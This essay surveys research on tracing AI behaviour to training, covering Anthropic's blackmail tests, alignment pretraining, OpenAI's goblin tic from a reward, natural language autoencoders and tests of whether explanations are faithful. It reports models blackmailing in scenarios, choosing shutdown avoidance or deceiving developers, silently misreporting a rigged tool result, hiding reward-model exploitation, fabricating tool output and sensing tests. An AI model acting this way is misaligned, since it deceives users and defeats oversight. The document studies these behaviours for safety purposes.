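The drop from 65% to 19% shows that text about well-behaved AIs can reduce blackmail. The origin claim is about what would have happened if the pretraining data had contained no fiction about hostile AIs. The drop does not settle this, because text about well-behaved AIs could reduce blackmail whatever caused it, just as glasses correct short sight whether or not it was inherited.

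Several remedies without fiction also worked. In one, the researchers trained Sonnet 4 on chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Just 3 million tokens of these chats reduced misbehavior to about 1%, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In another, they added tool descriptions to existing safety exercises. The tools were of no use in the exercises, but adding the descriptions still produced a small but significant improvement.

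A successful remedy does not necessarily identify the cause. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas also helped, as did including unused tools, but that does not show that the blackmail came from a lack of either. All these results fit the claim that safety training had gaps, because a gap can be filled in many ways. None of them shows that Claude fell back on science fiction. The stories may have worked by giving detailed examples of good judgment, regardless of any earlier fiction. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know exactly what the stories need to contain.

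Training can also stop a behavior in tests without removing its cause. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate near zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received that training. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios similar to the tests reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the responses in the examples also reasoned about values and ethics.

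### Training without talk of AI

Testing an origin claim properly means training a model without the suspected material. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion weights, far smaller than Claude. They trained four versions from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other.

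The researchers then described situations to each model and asked it to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second, held-out set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Held-out situations |
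|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The largest change, from 45% to 9%, is another successful remedy. The smaller drop, from 45% to 31%, is better evidence about origins because the researchers removed the suspected cause. It supports the claim that ordinary writing about AI makes these models more likely to choose misaligned actions. But the filtered model still chose them 31% of the time, so such writing cannot be the only cause.

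The evidence that adding bad examples makes a model worse is weaker. The documents about misaligned AIs had no effect on answers to the held-out questions, and after identical post-training, the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. With two options, a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned one half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% may reflect random choice more than a prediction that AIs behave badly.

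The experiment also cannot separate the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The filter removed research and news about AI along with stories about evil machines, and the added documents included imitation research papers, textbook chapters and news articles as well as science fiction. Each version was trained only once because of the cost, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

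The benefit of the good examples did last through post-training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model whose training included text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. To test Anthropic's claim about science fiction, researchers would have to remove the fiction about hostile AIs from the training data, keep the research and news, and run the finished model through the blackmail scenario. Tice and colleagues' models could not be run through that scenario because they were too small to use tools or reason over long documents.

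## Goblins in GPT-5 and tracing a habit through training

Anthropic attributed its models' blackmail partly to fiction in their pretraining text, but could not identify the stories responsible. The month before, OpenAI had traced a much more harmless habit to one part of its models' training. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why several GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The explanation relies, much as a historian's would, on dated counts, surviving records and comparisons between groups, and it does not describe any circuit in the models.

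### From a verbal tic to a reward

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurring expression that has little to do with what the context calls for. A safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time. OpenAI now calls these increases the first signs, but they could be described that way only after later events, just as nobody in 1618 could have said that the Thirty Years War had begun.

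The habit became obvious with GPT-5.4. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the Hacker News user pants2 quoted three examples from four messages in one chat, including "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast".

ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which added a system prompt describing how the model should talk. The "Nerdy" prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". When OpenAI sorted responses by personality, Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of them but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". If there were $R$ responses and $M$ mentions in total, the ratio between mentions per response under Nerdy and everywhere else is

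$$\frac{0.667M \,/\, 0.025R}{0.333M \,/\, 0.975R} \approx 78$$

The team then looked at reinforcement learning, where one scoring procedure rewarded the model for sounding like the Nerdy personality. They compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, this procedure gave higher average scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

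That could explain the goblins under Nerdy, but not those elsewhere. So the team tracked goblin mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. Goblins could spread everywhere and still cluster under Nerdy, because rates that grow by the same proportion can remain very unequal. For example, if rates of 78 and 1 both tripled, they would become 234 and 3.

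The last step is a feedback loop. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, so a model can learn to imitate a tic that earlier training rewarded. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The investigators also found that the model overused mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but that most of its mentions of frogs were appropriate.

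### Why an internet trend does not fit

OpenAI argues that if the models had picked up the habit from a general rise in online writing about goblins, it should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reports further figures from OpenAI's chart, which compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2. Mentions rose by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. A trend that affected all responses equally could not produce these differences.

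A weaker version of the rival explanation is still consistent with this evidence. The model could have learned about goblins from the web, and a playful prompt could have drawn them out. That would produce a large difference between Nerdy and Professional without a reward. The rise in mentions during training is better evidence against this explanation, because reinforcement learning does not add new web text. The audit also found a reward that would encourage such mentions. OpenAI's case therefore depends more on its training records than on the factor of 78, which mainly helped the investigators decide where to look.

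Outsiders rarely have such records. The best-known verbal habit of earlier models was overusing words like "delve". Wu and colleagues describe a study by Juzek and Ward that identified 21 overused words in scientific abstracts. The study pointed to training on human preferences as a plausible contributor, but the mechanism remains unsettled.

### Which links have evidence

Even with OpenAI's access, the evidence for the different steps is uneven.

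| Link in the account | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" became more common after GPT-5.1 | Measured | 175% rise in ChatGPT |
| Mentions clustered under Nerdy | Measured | 66.7% of mentions in 2.5% of responses |
| The Nerdy reward scored creature outputs higher | Measured | Same-task comparisons in 76.2% of datasets |
| The reward made creatures more common under Nerdy | Inferred | Mentions rose during training |
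| The habit spread from Nerdy to other settings | Inferred | Similar relative rises with and without the prompt |
| Reused outputs strengthened the habit | Mostly assumed | Creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data |
| GPT-5.5 acquired its habit by this route | Assumed | Its training began before OpenAI found the cause |

Given how reinforcement learning works, it is fairly safe to infer that higher scores for answers with goblins led to more goblins. It is less clear what earned those scores. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout than one without, so the reward may have favored playfulness in general rather than goblins specifically. OpenAI could test this by changing "goblin" to "problem" in finished answers and scoring both versions. If the scores barely changed, the model could still adopt another whimsical word after goblins were removed from the training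 data.

The inference about transfer is weaker. Another cause acting on both settings, such as another reward that favored vivid, informal answers, would also produce parallel rises. In the released models, mentions grew unevenly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, about fortyfold under Nerdy and less than fourfold under Friendly. This need not contradict the training measurements, because the other personalities have their own prompts, and an instruction to be professional may suppress a tendency the model has acquired. But "the habit spread" describes something different in training samples than in the product.

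### Why goblins, and why GPT-5.5

OpenAI never explains why the reward favored creatures. The Nerdy prompt also instructed the model to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a procedure that scores answers for that quality might well give higher scores to answers that mention goblins. A commenter replying to pants2 suggested that such metaphors are efficient, as when engineers say "gremlins in the machine" to convey hidden, unpredictable complexity in a few words. In Dray's terms, both suggestions explain how the preference was possible, but not why the word was "goblin" rather than "wizard". There may be no interesting reason, since a feedback loop can turn a small, accidental preference for one word into a large one.

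GPT-5.5 is a bigger gap in the account. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI left out GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. GPT-5.5 might still have been trained with the Nerdy reward, or it could have inherited the habit from fine-tuning examples that earlier models wrote. Copies of GPT-5.5 saved during training could help distinguish these possibilities. Mentions of goblins should already have been common before reinforcement learning began if the fine-tuning examples were responsible, and should have become more common during it if the reward was.

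OpenAI's remedies can't settle the question. In mid-March the company retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 fell. The drop confirms that the personality's prompt had been eliciting many of the goblins, but removing the prompt didn't change how the model had learned to mention them. For later training, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, so if the next model doesn't mention goblins, it will be unclear which change was responsible.

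### What retraining would add

OpenAI could separate the effects of the Nerdy reward and the fine-tuning data by training four versions of a model from the same saved copy, with the reward present or absent and creature words in the data kept or filtered out. If goblins spread beyond the Nerdy prompt in the version with the reward and filtered data, that would be good evidence of direct transfer. If they spread widely only when the model also trained on old outputs containing creature words, the feedback loop would be the main cause. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show whether the word "goblin" emerged by chance.

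Even these four new runs would answer a slightly different question from the one OpenAI asked. Biderman and colleagues point out that research on tracing behavior to data often confuses two questions: what would happen if developers changed the data and trained again, and how each example affected this particular model in the training it actually had. The new runs would show what such a reward generally does. They would support OpenAI's history of GPT-5.5 but not replace it, because that history is about one particular model.

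The closest public experiment used much smaller models. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on answers that all contained the word "goblin". They trained separate copies under different system prompts, then counted goblins under the training prompt and under others. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When they trained with the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt instead, the gap between the training prompt and the others was 62 percentage points in one experiment, so the habit was mostly confined to the training prompt.

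So a habit trained under a nerdy prompt does not automatically spread to other prompts, but earlier training can make it spread. Zhao and colleagues trained some models on goblins with no system prompt before training them under specific personas. The first round put goblins in 46% of answers under other prompts, and the second raised this to 68%. Without the first round, training under the personas left goblins in only 0.4% of answers under other prompts. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if reused outputs had already made goblins part of the model's ordinary style.

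These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding of equal relative growth. A fortyfold rise, from one answer in 10,000 to one in 250, still leaves goblins in just 0.4% of answers. The training also differed. Zhao and colleagues gave their models examples to copy, whereas OpenAI's reward only made some of the model's own outputs more likely.

### Just-so stories about finished networks

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued in 2023 that her field paid too little attention to this sort of history. In *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once admired small birds for showing Christian hospitality to the cuckoo chicks they fed in their nests. After Darwin studied how such behavior evolves, the birds seemed to have been tricked, though both explanations describe the same behavior.

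Saphra thinks researchers who examine only a finished network make the same mistake. They find a tidy pattern and tell a "just-so story" about its purpose. The pattern may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have mattered only for the development of something else, or it may be a side effect of training that does nothing. Interventions help, but she warns that they can push a network into unusual states where it behaves erratically for reasons unrelated to its normal strategy.

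She gives an example from her own research, in which her coauthors had found that text classifiers trained with different random seeds fell into clusters that generalized differently. The team suspected that training had trapped the models in separate regions, but one cluster might have consisted of slower models that would eventually join the other. The team could not tell which was true from the finished models alone. Copies saved during training showed that models near the center of either cluster became more firmly attached to it, though some others did move to the better one.

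*goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), a LessWrong post published just before OpenAI's explanation, tries to explain the goblins using only finished models. It reports about an hour of tests on five GPT-5 models. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G. Goblins appeared in two of 50 answers when the models were asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post treats this as evidence against a training artifact, on the grounds that one would have shown up in such simple tests, and leans slightly toward a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. The part about personas was close to the truth. The reasoning about training failed because the habit was using goblins as metaphors in explanations, and the prompts didn't ask for explanations. More varied prompts would have turned up more goblins, but prompting alone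 could not have revealed the reward behind the habit.

### What a training history leaves open

Saphra says that causal claims need interventions and that some claims need no history at all, so she does not claim that history can replace other methods. She writes that even ancient people could see that "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators." The last item is a joke about an old mistake, and it shows how easily a purpose that seems obvious can be wrong.

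A complete training history would still not explain how GPT-5.5 now produces the word "goblin". OpenAI's evidence is consistent with two possibilities. Training might have strengthened a general playful style that makes goblins more likely, or it might have made the word itself more likely whenever the model starts a metaphor. Suppressing the features for playfulness should remove the goblins in the first case but leave many of them in the second.

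Zhao and colleagues found a difference of this kind in their small models. They replaced a trained model's activations at one layer with those of the untrained model, either at the system prompt or at the tokens that mark the start of the reply. In models whose goblin mentions had not spread beyond the training prompt, replacing activations at the system prompt removed many of the mentions, while replacing those at the start of the reply did little. The model trained as a helpful assistant showed the reverse. Although the training examples were the same, the habit depended on activations in different places.

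The same activations can have opposite effects early in training and in the finished model. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied how Pythia models complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", but early in training the models prefer "John". The researchers measured this preference by subtracting the model's score for the repeated name from its score for the right one, and then disrupted the activations at the second "John". In an early copy of the 160-million-weight model, the disruption raised the average from −0.75 to about +0.2. In the finished model, it lowered the average from +3.79 to about −0.3. These activations therefore hindered the early model but help the finished one, so someone who studied only the finished model would miss their earlier effect, and someone who knew only the early history would recommend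 removing a part that the finished model needs.

GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI learned about the reward, so removing the reward could help only later models. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". It also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblin references.

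## Translating activations into prose

To find out how GPT-5.5 now produces the word "goblin", researchers would have to search for the right features, and they have to repeat much of that work for every new question. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published a quicker method, the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English. They used it to change the planned "rabbit" in Opus 4.6 to "mouse".

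Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". The paragraphs it produces often resemble a story about a character with plans and suspicions. Another language model writes them, and researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which sentence. Readers may still trust the paragraphs as much as they would trust a circuit, because they come from activations.

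### A round trip through English

The method uses two modified copies of the language model whose activations researchers want to understand. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of that activation. It does not receive the text that the original model was processing. The other copy, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from the description.

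Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a description of it written by the verbalizer AV, and $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate of $h$ from $z$. The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce its error, and the verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for smaller errors.

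Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

Ignoring the descriptions and always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. A score of 0.7 means the error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. To start training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned both copies on these guesses, which brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A penalty for drifting from the initial style helped keep the prose readable.

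The descriptions also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. A judge using the Opus descriptions to answer one set of classification questions was right 83% of the time at the start of training and 86% at the end.

### Why a high score permits false sentences

The loss measures how closely the reconstructed activation matches the original, not whether the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) give the example of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately". Suppose the description mentions these words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words to rebuild the activation. If so, it would do about as well if the description said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class. Šekrst and Geld compare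 this to a witness whose description lets the police pick a man out of a lineup but doesn't establish what he did that night.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point. Suppose the verbalizer swapped words by a fixed rule $\pi$, writing "tax" for "rabbit" and "rabbit" for "tax", and the reconstructor undid the swap before rebuilding the activation. Then

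$$\text{AR}\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = \text{AR}(z)$$

and every reconstruction would be exactly as good as before, although a human reader would think that the model was planning a rhyme about taxes. No reconstruction score can rule this out. The initial training on readable summaries makes such a wholesale swap unlikely, but that protection comes from the summaries, not from the score.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, tested how false the descriptions could get. They trained two autoencoders for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. The first started from Claude's sincere guesses about snippets of text, and the second from guesses they had told Claude to make false. The two reached nearly the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the finished descriptions against the text and judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's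 claims plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second's.

Part of the reason is probably that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. An autoencoder whose starting guesses covered only the end of the snippet reached an FVE of 0.67. A false claim can survive training if it helps the reconstructor, but training removes text that doesn't help at all. When every starting description ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 rounds.

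### A rigged calculator

A method that often produces false sentences can still be useful if researchers can check them another way. While testing Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user asked Opus to use a code tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although it was instructed to report results accurately.

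The transcript alone is consistent with Opus misreading the tool's result, distrusting the tool or lying about what it returned. The descriptions suggested that Opus had computed 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph. Features for "ends with 91" were active while Opus read the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to Opus's answer, but the earlier result had more influence.

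The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from. A further test would be to suppress the "ends with 91" features, which should make Opus more likely to report 492 if the claim is correct.

Neither the descriptions nor the graph establishes whether Opus meant to mislead the user. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the token where Opus gave the wrong report. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that Opus registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive. The timing fits their conclusion but is weak evidence for it, because the verbalizer may have left out an earlier intention. The graph shows only how two numbers competed.

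### Replies in Russian

Early copies of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. In one Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka. This does not seem to explain the reply, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

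According to the descriptions, Opus had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt contained so little evidence for this that the researchers guessed the training data included prompts translated into English and paired with replies left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of another language in English prompts. The researchers later found training data that matched this guess.

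The descriptions showed investigators where to look, as OpenAI's count of goblins by personality did. The malformed data is the evidence for the claim about where the behavior came from, and it would be equally strong evidence if the descriptions had been wrong about everything else. Only retraining without that data would show how much of the behavior it caused.

Other tools answer specific questions about an activation, but someone would have had to think to ask about Russian. Such a tool might also have answered yes only because the question mentioned Russian. The verbalizer was given no such hint, so its references to Russian are better evidence than a yes would have been.

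### Suspicion that the model never voiced

Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. In one run of the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But one description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Because nobody can directly observe what Opus believed, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make a model more or less suspicious and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. For each transcript, they had a grader read the descriptions for 50 random tokens from Opus's responses. They counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test.

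Anthropic first compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in ten of the evaluations, and in seven of those ten Opus never voiced any suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the well-known coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

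The researchers also altered Opus's activations. They found a direction that separates a prompt stating that the model is being tested from a similar prompt without that statement. In six evaluations, adding this direction made the descriptions mention testing more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

The remaining manipulation made the prompts more realistic. For example, Claude rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry question as a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven rewritten evaluations, though several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

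Šekrst and Geld object that these results show only that some internal state differs between tests and real use. A state that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same manipulations without being a belief about being tested. The objection is strong for the SWE-bench figure, because the grader counted as awareness one description in which the text was described only as consistent with the benchmark's task format. A model can recognize a format without suspecting that anyone is watching its behavior.

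The objection is weaker against the altered activations, because the direction came from an explicit statement about testing. Adding the direction mainly shows that the verbalizer can describe an idea inserted into the activations. Subtracting it is more informative, since a drop in mentions suggests that something similar was already in the activations. But suspicion matters mainly because it might change what Opus does, and none of the three manipulations tested whether it did.

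The measure can also miss suspicion. In the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than Opus expressed it in writing, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention suspicion. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model believed a scenario was real.

### Hidden codes

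Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could learn to pass information in a code that human readers would not notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, which should disrupt a code that depends on exact words or their order. FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced FVE much more, but this also removes ordinary information.

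These tests could miss a code that depends on which claims the verbalizer makes. If naming a certain king helped the reconstructor recover some unrelated property of the activation, a French translation would still name the king and so preserve the code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) looked for such codes using small models and texts built from templates, so that every claim was known to be true or false. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of this wording but still used the true claims, which suggests that the code was specific to the original verbalizer and reconstructor.

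Denamganaï swapped reconstructors in a similar way for two of Anthropic's released autoencoders and found signs of private conventions in the Gemma-3-12B autoencoder but not in the Qwen2.5-7B one.

### Themes, details and repetition

False statements in the descriptions are a bigger problem than codes. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which does not appear in the prompt.

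To measure how common such inventions are, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the input text. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. Zhang and Turner report that, for the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, 64% of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. Many false claims were related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

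Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared only once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though deleting a false claim tended to hurt reconstruction less than deleting a true one.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder suggests why. When the audit replaced single claims with false alternatives, the reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most instances of a topic that the activations were known to contain. Still, reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the gist of a description, so training would do little to correct a wrong name.

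Independent replications found that reliability got worse with training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained autoencoders for three open-weight models and found that, as reconstruction improved, the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support rose by up to 11 percentage points. In Zhang and Turner's ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6%. These models are much smaller than Opus and the judges differed, so the studies don't show that Anthropic was wrong to report a flat rate.

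Lek and colleagues tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge who saw only the description picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. For example, one source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the text was giving someone's real name, but it got the name wrong, first as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as "Tracy Ellzell".

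In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced a public version of the tool on the website Neuronpedia. They called confabulation "a significant shortcoming" and asked for reliable tests that are hard to game.

All these rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. Nobody has measured how often the claims about a model's thinking are true, and the advice to trust repeated claims may not apply to them. The same verbalizer writes the descriptions of ten neighboring tokens, and it learned its style from another model's guesses about what language models think. If it tends to report suspicion where there is none, it may repeat that error in all ten descriptions.

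### Where the right answer is known

A few experiments test claims about what a model knows or does, using cases where the researchers know the answer. In one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to exploit the biases of the scoring models used in training, and to hide this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that scoring models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Without seeing the training data, an AI investigator using the autoencoder discovered this underlying motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had other tools. The descriptions seem to have contained useful information, though most investigations still failed.

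Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Some descriptions of the made-up passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The grader wrongly flagged only about 1% of transcripts in which Qwen had made nothing up, so a mention of fabrication is good evidence in this setting.

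Results for hints are less encouraging. Denamganaï gave two models a hint test like those for written reasoning. A linear probe could recover from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that their own hint test stopped improving early in training, and suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probe counts against this as a general explanation. At least in those two models, the information was there and the verbalizer left it out. (Other researchers found that the descriptions gave no help in predicting how a changed prompt would change a model's behavior.)

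Denamganaï also tested whether a judge could use a description to tell a true account of a conversation from fluent accounts with one or two false details. The score runs from 0%, for a judge given mismatched evidence, to 100%, for a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the descriptions, and 92% to 100% with the transcript. The descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from, as we would expect, because training rewards descriptions that pick out an activation.

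### Rewarding better descriptions

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the reconstruction score rewards. When all activations have length 1, the smallest average error that any reconstructor can achieve for a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z) \rVert$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that receive that description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows it down to "east or west" is informative, but east and west average to zero, so the error is 2, the same as with no description at all.

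Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. Narrowing the answer to east or west then helps, because it rules out north and south. With this reward, most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, but the share fell to between 61% and 73%, from between 78% and 84% under the standard method on the same three models.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded the verbalizer directly for accuracy by having Claude Opus 4.8 score the claims in each description. When they used this reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, mostly by becoming vague. For a notice about a Korean language event that mentioned Cornell, the standard verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the reward referred to a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate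 with much less loss of detail.

The judge could check claims only against the text before the activation and samples of what the model might write next, so claims about the model's inner state did not affect the score. A verbalizer trained this way could become more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model's thinking. Its accuracy on claims that readers can check would therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on claims they can't.

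## Predicting what a changed prompt would do

A claim about a model's thinking usually implies something about how the model would have behaved in other circumstances. Researchers can therefore test any explanation, whether it is a story, a self-report or a list of features, even though they can't check it by reading the prompt. They give the explanation to an observer, change the prompt, and ask the observer to predict what the model will do. The explanation passes only if the observer predicts better than someone who has read only the transcript.

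Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, write the test as a difference in accuracy:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Accuracy is the share of altered inputs for which the observer correctly predicts the model's answer, measured once with the explanation and once without it. If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the gain is 5 points and the normalized gain is 25%, because the observer makes a quarter fewer errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

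### Penguins, pork belly and a swerving car

The idea predates chatbots, but Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to apply it to altered inputs and free-form written explanations. They called the property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its answer is correct, but its explanation led the reader to predict a different one.

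GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. That explanation implies that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it isn't. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, readers correctly predicted the models' answers from their explanations about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.012) with how well it predicted the answers, which supports Velleman's warning about satisfying stories.

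Chen and colleagues did not subtract what readers could have predicted without the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026) subtracted this baseline in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and found that explanations helped both people and language models predict a model's behavior. The gain was about 30 points for a weaker model acting as the observer and about 15 for a stronger one, which could already predict more without the explanations.

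Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. The models' explanations of their own answers gave a normalized gain of 11% to 37%. They also helped slightly more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight into four men or swerve into four women. It chose to continue straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

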